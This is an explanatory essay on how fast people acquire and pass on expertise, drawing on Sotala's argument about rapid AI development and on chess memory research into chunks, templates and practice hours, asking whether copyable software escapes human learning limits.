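# How fast people learn and pass on expert knowledge, and whether software that copies knowledge removes the limit

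## The argument that slow human learning limits the growth of intelligence

Human expertise takes years to build and does not pass directly from one person to another. Training a heart surgeon takes more than a decade of medical school and supervised operating, and an experienced surgeon can shorten that only by explaining, demonstrating and correcting. A company can duplicate a trained AI model by copying a file to another computer and starting the program. The copy can immediately do whatever the original could do when the company saved the file. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude from such contrasts that slow human learning has held back the growth of intelligence, and that AI capabilities could grow much faster because software escapes this limit.

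### Learning, transfer and storage

Speed of learning, speed of transfer and amount stored are easy to confuse. Speed of learning is the skill or knowledge gained per hour or per practice attempt. Speed of transfer is how quickly one mind or model can start using knowledge that another already has. Amount stored is how much a mind or model holds at a given moment. A library stores far more than any of its readers, but it does not learn. Fast copying is also not evidence that software learns quickly, because a model could need a thousand times more practice than a person to master a game and still be copied in minutes.

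The amount stored is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can identify one item among about a million.

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the computer runs the model on some examples, measures the error in its output and works out the gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that would reduce that error. It then adjusts the weights and repeats the process with more examples. During ordinary use the weights stay fixed. A model can use a document it is given to answer a question, but nothing of the document remains in the weights afterwards. Copying the weights copies everything the model learned in training. A file of 100 billion weights at 16 bits each contains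 1.6 trillion bits. A connection carrying 10 billion bits a second can deliver it in under three minutes.

Engineers measure training computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Because the totals are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A training run three orders of magnitude larger than another uses a thousand times as many operations.

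Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. Here, the growth of intelligence means growth in the general ability of people, institutions and AI systems to solve problems. By that measure, intelligence grows when a country trains twice as many surgeons, even if no surgeon is any cleverer, or when a company runs a thousand copies of one model. Both spread existing knowledge without adding to it, and long-run growth also needs someone or something to discover new knowledge.

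### The premises

The argument rests on four claims, and evidence could count against each of them separately.

1. Expertise consists largely of a great many learned patterns. Studies of what experts notice and remember, such as the work on chess players' memory, can test this.
2. People acquire the patterns slowly, and one person at a time. The test is how long experts take to train, and how much of that time good teaching saves.
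3. Software could acquire the patterns faster, and could copy them once it had them. Faster learning and copying need separate tests, since a system might manage either without the other.
4. Acquiring expertise is what limits growth. To test this, one would look for cases in which expertise was plentiful and see whether progress sped up or something else held it back.

The conclusion depends most on the claim that slow human learning limits the growth of intelligence. If experiments can't be sped up, or if computers are scarce, then fast learning and easy copying of knowledge could change little, even if the argument's other claims are true.

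Most of the material for the argument comes from Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, published in *Physica Scripta* in 2017. Sotala asks how much more capable than people AI could become, and how much time and how many resources that would take. He starts from the psychology of expertise rather than from the older argument that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same in turn. He defends versions of the first three claims but never quite asserts the fourth.

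### Expertise as mental representations

He treats intelligence here as the ability to predict. An intelligent agent learns, from as few observations as possible, which of its actions will best further its goals. He considers human expertise to be the same ability within a single field, and he attributes it to mental representations, a broad term for the structures that make up the content of a person's thinking.

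In the psychologist Gary Klein's model of expert decisions, an experienced firefighter recognises a fire as, for example, a typical garage fire. The firefighter then knows which goals are sensible, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what the usual responses are. If the situation is unfamiliar, the expert mentally simulates how it arose and what each action would do. Novices are more likely to weigh every option carefully, but they often do badly because they cannot tell which facts matter.

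An expert can act on knowledge that he cannot yet teach to others, as in one of Klein's cases that Sotala retells. A fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house, with little effect. The lieutenant sensed that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Just after they left, the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he had not known about. At first he attributed his decision to extra-sensory perception, but in a later interview he could list what had bothered him: the fire did not react to water as it should, and the room was too hot for a small kitchen fire and too quiet for so much heat.

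Representations come from practice, and practice works only with feedback. Sotala draws on a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers do not. A weather forecaster does the same kind of task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right. An intelligence analyst may get a new kind of problem each time and never find out whether the analysis was right. Daniel Kahneman and Klein add that the field itself must have stable links between cues a person can identify and what happens next. They find almost no such links for the value of individual stocks or for long-range political events.

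Part of the slowness of human learning comes from the field being learned rather than from how people are built, and a field that gives people no feedback would not give machines any either. Sotala partly answers this by arguing that a field's predictability depends on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorological theory. By the time he wrote, software using people's Facebook "likes" could produce personality profiles slightly more accurate than those by their friends. A system that found cues people miss would get usable feedback where people get noise. These examples show that a field can become more predictable, but not how much more predictable politics or the stock market could become.

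Sotala's argument is less secure when he extends it from people to machines. Machine learning systems also pick out the features of their data that matter for a decision. Sotala considers this a real similarity, though he grants that the systems of 2017 had far more limited models of the world than people do. He then assumes that any future superintelligence would depend at least partly on learned models of this kind, arguing that nobody had offered a serious alternative account of expertise. This is a reasonable working assumption, but psychologists developed the account by studying people, and it might fit machines only loosely.

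### Forecasters who share what they find

The best evidence in the paper on transfer comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a given date. The organisers graded them by Brier score, where lower is better and random guessing gives 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the other forecasters 0.37. Teams that shared information beat individuals with comparable training by 0.05 to 0.10 points at the end of the first year and by 0.02 to 0.08 at the end of the second.

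Sotala thinks the teams gained less than they might have because each member had to learn much of the same material independently and could share findings only as fast as people write and read. The contest measured the benefit of teamwork but did not vary how fast members communicated, so the idea that reading and writing held them back is an inference, which Sotala words as "it seems likely". Some of the benefit of teamwork may come from disagreement, and faster reading would not obviously increase that part.

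He then imagines a forecaster without this handicap. To predict whether Saudi Arabia will agree to cut oil production, it might send one process to study the country's finances and another to study what drives oil prices, while a main process keeps track of the overall question. He borrows LIDA, a computer model of the mind, to show how such streams of attention could share findings. In LIDA, incoming information calls up associations from memory, and small pieces of code form coalitions that compete to direct attention. The winning coalition's content goes out to the whole system, which then chooses an action. In Sotala's version, any coalition that passes a threshold gets its own stream, with its own workspace, and each stream stores what it learns in shared memories. A supervising stream judges the others' progress and divides resources among them.

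In that design, whatever one stream learns is available to the rest, so transfer is not a separate task. Sotala offers the design only as an illustration. It differs from running copies of a finished model, which start out identical but drift apart as each learns from new material, so someone has to find a way to pool what they learn. Geoffrey Hinton's later comparison of brains with digital models centers on this pooling.

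Sotala also considers the size of mental simulations. Klein found that people's simulations tend to stop at around three causal factors and six steps, and suspected that the limit comes from working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind at once. Computer models already handled thousands of variables. But Sotala warns against equating working memory with a computer's memory chips. Adding chips to a computer that simulated a human brain would not enlarge the simulated brain's working memory, which may depend on how well the brain separates relevant information from irrelevant. Larger simulations would need better algorithms as well as more hardware.

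### How fast software could learn

The quality of a simulation depends on the patterns it uses, so the later part of the paper considers how quickly a system could acquire them. Sotala begins with differences in how quickly people learn. Some child prodigies reach an adult professional's level with far fewer hours of training, and they tend to have exceptional working memories and pay close attention to detail. Children who already play one instrument learn a second faster, perhaps because reading the notes no longer takes up their attention. Quick learners make far fewer errors the second time they play a piece, while slower learners seem either not to notice their mistakes or not to remember them.

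From this he infers that AI with the equivalent of a larger working memory and better control of attention could learn more complicated things in one go, and from less data. He adds that AI could also learn more by putting in more effort. Chess players improve most by studying grandmasters' games, predicting each move and working out what they missed whenever they guess wrong. People can keep this up only for limited periods, but a system with enough computing power could apply the same method to everything it takes in.

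Sotala calls it "an open question" how far all this could outrun human learning. He expects sharply diminishing returns to intelligence at some point, but sees no reason why they should begin at the human level, because the brain is limited by things largely unrelated to the value of intelligence: the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs, the speed of signals in neurons, and the space that wiring takes up. He concedes that returns could have been diminishing all along and still have been large enough for evolution to favor more intelligence. He cites a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people in the United States as evidence that greater ability continues to bring benefits.

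| Group | Share with a doctorate | Share with a patent |
|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability | 20% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% in ability | 32% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | figure not given | 19% |

The table records career outcomes such as patents, which depend on ambition, schooling and choice of job as well as on how fast someone learns. It does not measure skill gained per hour. The pattern is evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering near the top of the human range, but it does not show what happens beyond that range.

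Another objection, which Sotala attributes to Bill Hibbard, is that gaining knowledge requires interacting with the world, which takes time for any learner. Sotala replies that recorded material can also provide feedback. A chess student can test a prediction without playing anyone by guessing a grandmaster's next move and then looking it up, and the Go program AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from games against itself. Online conversations could similarly be used to test predictions about how people behave. The reply works best for mathematics, software security and games. Sotala expects that physics would probably require new experiments, but he suggests that AI might gain enough from the faster fields alone.

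### From faster learning to faster growth

Sotala's conclusions are milder than the argument others might build on them. He sees a reasonable chance that AI will come to substantially outperform people in many fields. He writes that the speed of this change would depend on how quickly better algorithms and hardware become available. At least part of the limit would therefore lie outside learning and sharing. In a draft from before peer review, Sotala (2016) considered plausible a scenario in which AI becomes a dominant actor within "mere days or weeks". In the reviewed manuscript, he gives no such time scale and writes that a rise to significant real-world capability in "a relatively brief time" cannot be ruled out.

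The physicist David Deutsch doubts that AI would be a break with the past, since billions of people are already general intelligences. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections, quotes him and answers that simply being digital would give AI minds transformative advantages in speed, ease of copying and the ability to coordinate on goals. Ease of copying is the strongest of these replies to Deutsch, because each person has to learn from the beginning. But a million copies of one expert would lack the varied knowledge of a million people who trained separately, because the copies would all share that expert's gaps.

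*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, estimates how much automated researchers could speed up AI progress. It imagines a leading laboratory replacing a few hundred researchers and engineers with more than 100,000 times as many automated ones, running at ten or more times human speed. In 2024, algorithms were improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. The chapter suggests that the automated researchers could achieve ten years of progress at that rate, or five orders of magnitude, within a year. This forecast assumes that a shortage of skilled researchers sets the pace of progress, an assumption that economists' growth models try to test.

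## How experts store what they know: chunks and templates

Psychologists have mainly used chess players to test the claim that expertise consists largely of learned patterns. Chess players have numerical skill ratings and need years of practice to reach a professional level. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) compares the game to the fruit fly because psychologists have long used chess as a model for studying mental processes. In the best-known experiments, which test memory, a player looks at a position for a few seconds and then tries to rebuild it on an empty board.

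### What players remember after five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot set the pattern for these experiments with a study, published in 1946, of how chess players choose their moves. He found that strong and weak players differed little in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters considered better moves, while weaker players spent much of their time on bad ones.

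Their memories differed far more. De Groot showed players positions from unfamiliar master games for 2 to 15 seconds. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that a grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after 2 to 5 seconds, and the weakest player barely half.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a class A player (a good amateur, two grades below master) and a beginner. They took positions from published games between strong players, half from the middle game (24 to 26 pieces) and half from the endgame (12 to 15). For comparison, they rearranged the pieces of some positions at random. The players saw each position for five seconds, then rebuilt it with no time limit.

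On the middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the class A player eight and the beginner four. The gap was smaller on the endgame positions, where they placed about eight, seven and four. On the random boards, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

A better general memory would have helped the master on the random boards too. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013), a review of chess research, reports that masters' general memory is no better than average, even among those who can play many games at once without seeing the boards.

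Three players are a small sample, and this master scored well below de Groot's, who had typically placed 23 or 24 pieces out of 25. Chase and Simon's master complained that some positions looked unreasonable or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, so they tried nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles. The master's score rose from 62% to 81%, the class A player's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%. The master recognised four of the nine positions but recalled them hardly better than the others.

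### Using pauses to find the chunks

People can hold only a few separate items in short-term memory, the store that keeps a telephone number in mind while someone dials it. A master who remembers 20 pieces must therefore be storing them in groups. Chase and Simon explained this with chunks, which are groups of items that long practice has bound into single units and that the expert recognises at a glance. If short-term memory has room for about five chunks, each must contain four or five pieces.

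Recognition is too fast for players to describe how they do it, so Chase and Simon tried to identify the chunks from the pauses between pieces as players set them out. In a copying task, the position stayed in view on a second board, and players could glance at it as often as they wished. Chase and Simon assumed that a player took in one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after a single glance were seldom more than two seconds apart. When a player looked back at the other board between two pieces, the gap averaged 2.8 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the player.

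They then applied a two-second limit to the recall task, which had no glances to observe. Pieces that a player placed within two seconds of each other counted as one chunk, and a longer pause marked the start of another.

To check this rule, they noted whether each piece attacked or defended the one placed before it, stood next to it, or matched it in colour or type. Pieces placed in quick succession had far more of these relations than expected by chance. Pieces on either side of a long pause were related about as often as two pieces picked at random. The patterns were similar in copying and recall, with correlations of 0.89 for short gaps and 0.91 for long ones (1 would be perfect agreement).

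Of the master's 77 chunks in 14 positions, 60 were familiar formations: chains of pawns, kings behind their pawns after castling, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

The master recalled more chunks per position than the weaker players, recalling 7.7 against 5.7 for the class A player and 5.3 for the beginner. This contradicted the prediction that stronger players, having the same number of places in short-term memory as everyone else, would recall larger chunks but not more of them. His first chunk was larger, as predicted, averaging 3.8 pieces in the middle game against 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. Chase and Simon suggested that he might be organising chunks into larger wholes or filling in part of the board from general knowledge. De Groot had pointed out that a player could get more than 44% of the pieces right by setting out the average position from master games.

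*Expert Chess Memory*, a later replication with different equipment, confirmed the two-second boundary but found much larger chunks in masters than the original study had. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that the largest chunk in a master's reconstruction averaged about ten pieces, and that masters recalled only about four chunks per position.

### From recall scores to 50,000 chunks

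In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer program called MAPP to estimate how many chunks a chess master knows. MAPP stored patterns of pieces in a discrimination net, which is a branching series of tests. One test might be whether a white pawn stands on a particular square, and the answer determines the next test. Each path leads to a stored pattern.

A net of this kind can search a large store quickly. Gobet gives the theory's time for each test as a hundredth of a second. Sixteen yes-or-no tests can distinguish 65,536 patterns, so a player with an evenly branching net could identify one of 50,000 chunks in about a sixth of a second.

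To imitate the recall task, MAPP picked out conspicuous pieces one at a time and ran the pieces around each of them through the net. Whenever this led to a stored pattern, the program put the pattern's label into a simulated short-term memory that held up to seven. It then rebuilt the board from the labels. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, MAPP's accuracy was 73%, and Gobet places it between class A players and masters.

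Simon and Gilmartin then estimated that a grandmaster's recall would require 10,000 to 100,000 stored patterns, and later writers often quote 50,000. Gobet explains in *Chunks* that the figure comes from simulation and mathematical extrapolation, not from a count of the chunks in any player's memory. Simon and Chase noted that a competent English speaker knows a similar number of words, and thought that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years.

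The range is wide partly because recall rises slowly as the store grows. Gobet and Simon tested a later program of the same family with up to 70,000 chunks. Its recall closely followed a simple formula, in which a and b are constants:

recall = a + b × log(number of chunks)

Each tenfold increase in chunks therefore adds the same number of percentage points to recall, so a small difference in recall produces a large difference in the estimated number of chunks. If ten times as many chunks added 20 points, for example, a player who recalled 80% of a board would need 10^(5/20), or about 1.8, times as many chunks as one who recalled 75%. The master in the 1973 experiment scored 62% on one set of positions and 81% on another. Under the same assumption, that difference would change the estimate of the master's chunks almost ninefold.

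The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that about 2,500 chunks could be enough, because one chunk can cover many arrangements if players store a formation without its colour or exact place on the board. Gobet and Simon tested this by showing 25 players ordinary positions and mirror images. One kind of reflection, from top to bottom, swapped White's and Black's arrangements, and the other swapped left and right. Neither changed which pieces attacked or defended which, so players who stored only these relations should have recalled every version equally well.

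| Players | Original positions and positions with colours reversed | Positions with left and right exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% correct | 62.9% correct |
| Experts, one grade below master | 49.7% | 38.6% |
| Class A players | 34.5% | 27.5% |

Exchanging the left and right sides of chess positions lowered recall by about 10 percentage points on average. The computer program, which stored every chunk with its exact location, lost 11.4 points on the same comparison. Gobet and Simon conclude that 50,000 chunks is not an excessive estimate.

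The result is strong evidence that location matters, but weaker evidence that colour does. Reversing only the colours made no reliable difference to the players. It also made little difference to the program, even though the program's chunks included colour, because many formations occur on both sides. Gobet and Simon also grant that players may store some patterns with exact locations and others more abstractly, so the number of chunks could be below 50,000.

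### Why psychologists revised the theory

In the original theory, a player who sees a board for five seconds keeps it in short-term memory, because even one new long-term chunk takes about eight seconds to form. Any other demanding task should therefore make the player forget the board. In 1976 the psychologist Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them another task in the meantime. As Gobet reports, overall recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even looking for the best move in a different position did not significantly reduce recall.

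Players can also remember several boards shown in succession. In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions for five seconds each. Players recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces as the number of boards rose, but strong players still recalled more pieces than the original theory allowed. With training, one master raised his limit to nine boards and replaced as many as 160 pieces correctly. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* cites the recall of several boards and the weak effect of interruptions as evidence that parts of the original theory were wrong.

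The 1973 finding about random boards also needed correction. Gobet describes a review of about a dozen experiments in which players saw a random board for five seconds. Masters then placed an average of 5.5 pieces, and the weakest players 2.6. Most of the experiments had been too small to detect this difference reliably. The difference fits the chunking theory well, because a random board contains a few familiar formations by accident, and someone who knows more formations will spot more of them.

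### Templates and the CHREST program

Gobet and Simon kept the idea of chunks and added templates. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots that a player can fill within seconds. The core typically contains about a dozen pieces from a common kind of position, such as those from the Caro-Kann Defence, a standard opening. The slots hold details that vary from game to game, such as where other pieces stand, possible moves or a plan of attack. Some slots start with a usual value, which the player corrects if the board differs.

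A master who sees a familiar kind of position first recognises a few chunks, which bring the template to mind. He then fills its slots with the details of this board, perhaps another three or four chunks. Since the template is already in long-term memory, an interruption does not destroy it. He can remember several boards by keeping one template in mind for each.

Templates also reduce the number of patterns a player needs to store, because one template covers many similar positions. An exact arrangement of 15 pieces seldom occurs twice, so a player who relied on fixed chunks of that size would need a vast number of them to recognise positions often.

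The computer program CHREST implements the theory. For the mirror-image study, Gobet and Simon trained a simplified version on several thousand grandmaster positions. It selected 20 squares at random in each position, about as many points as people look at in five seconds. It then ran the pieces within two squares of each through its net, and enlarged the net when it met a new pattern. In the full theory, a slot forms when several branches of the net test for the same kind of information, such as the same type of piece. Gobet reports that another version reproduced players' eye movements in considerable detail.

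The evidence for templates is less direct than the evidence for chunks. Gobet and Simon expect masters to have several thousand templates, each taking perhaps hours to learn, but these figures come from the theory. They also expected the largest chunks, which they took to be template cores, to be bigger in normal positions than in mirror images. The largest chunk averaged 7.7 pieces in normal positions and 7.0 to 7.2 with left and right exchanged, a difference too small to be conclusive.

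### Long-term working memory

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a rival account in 1995. In their theory of long-term working memory, experts learn to store new information directly in long-term memory, along with cues for retrieving it. They call a well-practised system of such cues a retrieval structure. The old memory trick of imagining each item on a list at a different place in a familiar building works the same way.

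Part of the evidence came from tests of digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat after one presentation. Chase and Ericsson studied someone who had trained for this task. In Gobet's account, the person learns to link the digits to existing knowledge and has a retrieval structure ready before the first digit arrives. When items come at about one a second, the structure works for only one kind of material. Practice with digits therefore does not transfer to other items, whereas it would if short-term memory itself had grown.

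Ericsson and Kintsch suggested that chess experts have a mental board on which they can store each piece at its square. This explains why they still remember a position after an interruption. Gobet objects that a player would have to store 32 pieces in five seconds, or one every 0.16 seconds, while the other memory experts Ericsson and Kintsch discuss needed at least a second per item. If masters had a place ready for every piece, they should also do well on random boards and endgames. Yet they recall only five or six pieces from random boards, and the master in the 1973 experiment recalled only about eight of the 12 to 15 pieces in endgames.

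Ericsson and Kintsch could reply that experts store whole patterns in the retrieval structure instead of single pieces. Gobet accepts that this version fits more of the data, but it explains recall largely by recognition, as the chunking theory does. He is comparing his own theory with its competitors, and Ericsson and Kintsch's theory is vague enough that he has to choose how to interpret it. The two theories have much in common, since the slots in a template are a kind of retrieval structure.

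### Expert memory outside chess

Gobet lists studies that found experts' better memory for meaningful material not only in chess but also in Go, bridge, music, electronics, computer programming and basketball. He also cites work showing that physicists group problems by their underlying principles, while novices pay more attention to surface features. Researchers have found similar differences in programming and medicine.

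These studies support the idea that experts store knowledge in organised units, but they do not show that a doctor or a programmer needs 50,000 of them. The chess estimate depends on defining a pattern exactly, which researchers can do for a board with 64 squares and six types of piece. It is much less clear what counts as one pattern in medicine. The work on physics also suggests that experts use abstract principles that apply to many cases, and an expert with enough of these might need fewer specific patterns.

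The memory test is an odd measure of skill, because experts seldom have to reproduce a scene after seeing it for five seconds. *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, by Gobet and Waters, discusses an objection by Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang, who argue that theories of how memory works step by step have trouble explaining experts' recall in fields where recall is an artificial task. Chess players' memory for positions could be a by-product of practice that plays only a small part in their skill.

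### From recognising positions to choosing moves

Chase and Simon had an answer to this objection. In their theory, each familiar chunk works like the first half of an if-then rule, so recognising the formation brings a possible move to mind. The player then examines that move by imagining the positions that would follow. This would explain why de Groot's masters found good moves without considering more moves than weaker players did. This theory is also a more detailed version of the account of recognition that Sotala takes from Klein's studies of firefighters.

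The program MAPP recalled chess positions better than class A players, but it modelled only memory and had no rules for choosing moves. To choose good moves, a player also needs to know what each pattern means and which moves suit it. Template theory includes this knowledge as part of expertise, so counting chunks measures only part of what an expert has learned.

Holding gave search a larger role, arguing that masters look ahead more and better than weaker players, judge the resulting positions more accurately, and know more. In his view, general features of a position can suggest moves without the player recognizing chunks. Gobet considers this theory too vague to turn into a working model. Its treatment of memory also fits poorly with the mirror-image results and the evidence that chunks exist. But those results concern how players remember a board, so they do not rule out that search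 contributes as much as recognition when players choose a move.

Trevor Robbins and colleagues compared the two abilities more directly in an experiment that Gobet also describes. Players did a second task while they either memorised a position or solved a chess problem. A second task involving images and space cut recall by more than two thirds, but cut performance on the problems by only about one third. A purely verbal task had little effect on recall. Remembering and solving therefore seem to use some of the same mental resources, but solving suffers less when another task is using them. The experiment did not establish how much of the players' remaining ability to solve problems came from search.

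Recognition and search may also be hard to separate. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* proposes that templates help players look ahead by letting them store information in long-term memory quickly and search through types of position as well as individual moves. A stronger player may see further ahead because recognition makes each step easier. If so, comparing how many moves strong and weak players consider would understate the contribution of search, since a master could learn more from each line he examined.

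Recognising learned patterns can be enough for a computer to play very strong chess, at least in fast games. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, from Google DeepMind, describes a neural network with 270 million weights that reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, without looking ahead through possible moves. The network still learned its patterns largely from the results of search, because it was trained on 10 million games with 15 billion evaluations from Stockfish, a chess engine that does search.

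Such networks may also learn something more general than a list of familiar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a chess network of the same size and tested it on positions very different from those in its training data. It consistently chose legal moves, so it had learned rules that applied to unfamiliar boards. A human beginner can do the same after a short explanation of how the pieces move, but playing well on an unfamiliar board takes much more than choosing legal moves.

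## How long it takes a person to become an expert

If expertise were only a store of patterns, a person could acquire it in weeks. In the original chunking theory, one new chunk takes about eight seconds to form in long-term memory. The usual estimate for a chess master, which comes from computer simulation, is 50,000 chunks:

8 seconds × 50,000 chunks = 400,000 seconds, or about 111 hours

At eight seconds per chunk, someone who studied eight hours a day would finish in two weeks. The number of chunks is uncertain, but the full range of 10,000 to 100,000 gives only 22 to 222 hours, and real masters need thousands. Either masters spend most of their time on something other than storing patterns, or learning a chunk outside the laboratory takes far longer than eight seconds.

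### How long chess masters practise

Simon and Chase estimated in 1973 that a chess master has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours playing or studying the game, and a class A player 1,000 to 5,000. They also thought becoming a grandmaster takes about a decade of intense commitment. Psychologists later applied this "ten-year rule" to expertise in general.

Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, tested the estimate on 104 Argentine players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. For each year of their chess careers, the players wrote down how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had studied or played with others. Gobet and Campitelli used old rating lists to find when the stronger players first reached 2200 points, the usual threshold for a master, and added up the hours that 34 players had needed to get there.

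| Practice before reaching master level | Average | Fewest hours | Most hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4,325 | 728 | 16,120 |
| With others, including tournament games | 6,727 | 1,612 | 14,196 |
| Total | 11,053 | 3,016 | 23,608 |

The average total is about a hundred times the calculated 111 hours, or 13 minutes per chunk instead of eight seconds. Even the fastest player took 27 times as long as calculated.

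The players were recalling habits from many years earlier, and memory errors would make the spread look wider than it was. The most extreme figures also come from one player each. The standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, was 5,538 hours, so most of the masters probably needed between about 5,500 and 16,600 hours. That is still a threefold range, and it leaves out players who never became masters. Some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without reaching 2200.

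The ten-year rule is only approximate. Bobby Fischer nearly fits it, with his first grandmaster result nine years after he started to play. But Ruslan Ponomariov and Peter Leko both started at seven and became grandmasters at 14, and Magnus Carlsen, who said he hardly played before he turned eight, earned the title at 13. It takes about ten years to reach 10,000 hours at three hours a day, so a child who practises more each day, or who needs fewer hours, can become an expert sooner.

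### What takes up the rest of the time

A learner needs eight seconds to store a pattern he has already picked out. A chess player also has to discover which patterns are worth storing, connect them with good moves, wait to see whether those moves work, and relearn whatever he forgets. All of this could happen at once, and the evidence is better for some of it than for the rest.

Good evidence shows that people need to use a piece of knowledge several times before they can rely on it. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students using educational software. A typical student got 65% of answers right when first trying a skill and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. If a chess player needed seven one-minute attempts to learn each chunk, 50,000 chunks would take about 5,800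 hours, which is within the range that masters report. The one-minute figure is a guess, and chess chunks differ from school skills, but such repetition could account for much of the gap.

Later repetitions also tend to bring smaller gains. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* tracks Chinese pupils practising individual pitches. Average correctness rose from 0.656 on the first practice of a pitch to 0.704 on the fifth, but only to 0.727 on the thirtieth. Fewer pupils reached the higher counts, so some of the late gain may be due to differences between the pupils who kept practising and those who stopped.

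Chess ratings follow a similar pattern. Gobet and Campitelli fitted this formula to their players, using a logarithm to base 10:

rating = 946 + 243 × log(hours of practice with others) + 168 if the player ever had a coach

By this formula, going from 100 hours of practice to 1,000 adds 243 rating points, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000. A player rated 2000 would need six to seven times as much total practice to reach 2200. This suggests why the last steps to mastery take so long, although the formula compares different players at one time instead of following each player's progress, and it accounts for only about 36% of the variation in ratings.

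Having had a coach counts for as much in the formula as nearly five times the practice with others. This might be a sign that players lose time working out what to study. But talented and ambitious players may be more likely to find coaches, so the figure does not measure what coaching adds. The tutoring experiments described in a later section are a better test.

MAPP could recall chess positions but not choose a move, so learning to connect patterns with actions must take additional time, but we can't tell from the program how much. Template theory could also account for the missing time, since learning four thousand templates at two hours each would take 8,000 hours. But the number of templates and the hours per template are only examples within the range the theory assumes, so the match with real masters is not independent evidence.

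Chess players get slow feedback from results, since a tournament game can last for hours and produces only one. They get faster feedback by going over the game together afterwards, when a weaker player can learn a lot from a stronger one. In a survey by Neil Charness and colleagues, players rated tournament play as the most important activity for improving. Players surely forget some of what they study, but forgetting is the least certain item because a questionnaire about hours cannot separate time spent relearning from time spent learning something new.

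### Deliberate practice and its critics

The threefold range among masters could mean that some people learn faster or that some practise better. Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer argued for the second explanation in 1993, attributing differences in performance to the amount of deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance. Such practice is usually hard and unenjoyable, and people can keep it up for only a few hours a day. Ericsson and his colleagues accepted that inherited traits might affect motivation and general energy, but not that inherited mental ability limits what someone can achieve.

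Their evidence was that more skilled musicians had done more deliberate practice. Other researchers found the same pattern in karate, football, hockey, skating and wrestling. Ericsson could also cite his earlier experiments, in which ordinary students trained to remember digits until they outperformed people whose exceptional memories had seemed innate.

The sports and music findings are all correlations. People who improve quickly may enjoy practice more and get more encouragement, and so practise more, in which case talent would explain some of their extra practice. The memory experiments avoid this problem because the students trained under observation, but repeating digits is a narrow skill.

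Gobet and Campitelli's results count against the strong version of the claim, that practice is enough. Some players practiced for 25,000 hours without becoming masters, and the slowest master needed eight times as many hours as the fastest. Because total hours mix deliberate practice with casual play, Charness and his colleagues had argued that solitary study is the best measure of deliberate practice. In their data, it was more strongly linked to ratings than practice with others was. When Gobet and Campitelli counted only solitary study, the range was even wider, with the slowest master needing 22 times as many hours as the fastest. Unless the slowest players wasted nearly all of their time alone, something besides the amount of practice must have mattered.

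The age at which people start may matter. Chess players who took up the game seriously at a younger age had higher ratings, even among players with the same total practice. About one in four of those who became serious by the age of 12 reached international master or grandmaster level, compared with one in 55 of those who started later, though the sample included only about a dozen players at international level. In Ericsson's framework, early starters do better because they have more years to practice, but this doesn't explain the difference between players with equal hours. Young brains may learn chess more easily, or gifted children may take the game seriously sooner.

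People who start younger do not become experts in fewer years. Nikolai Krogius compared chess grandmasters who had learned the game at about six and a half with others who had learned at about 13 and a half. The early starters had their first grandmaster result at 22.8 on average, 16.3 years after learning the game. The late starters had theirs at 25.3, after 11.7 years.

Critics of deliberate practice usually report how much of the variance in performance it explains, where variance measures how widely people's results are spread. If practice explained all of it, one could predict everyone's skill exactly from their hours. Research Live's *10,000 hours to genius theory questioned* reports that David Hambrick and colleagues combined eight studies of musicians, most of them pianists, and found that deliberate practice explained 30% of the variance. For chess, the result depends on the sample.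 The same eight measures of practice and background explained 55% of the variance in ratings in a 1996 study by Charness and colleagues, and 34% in a study by Gobet and Campitelli.

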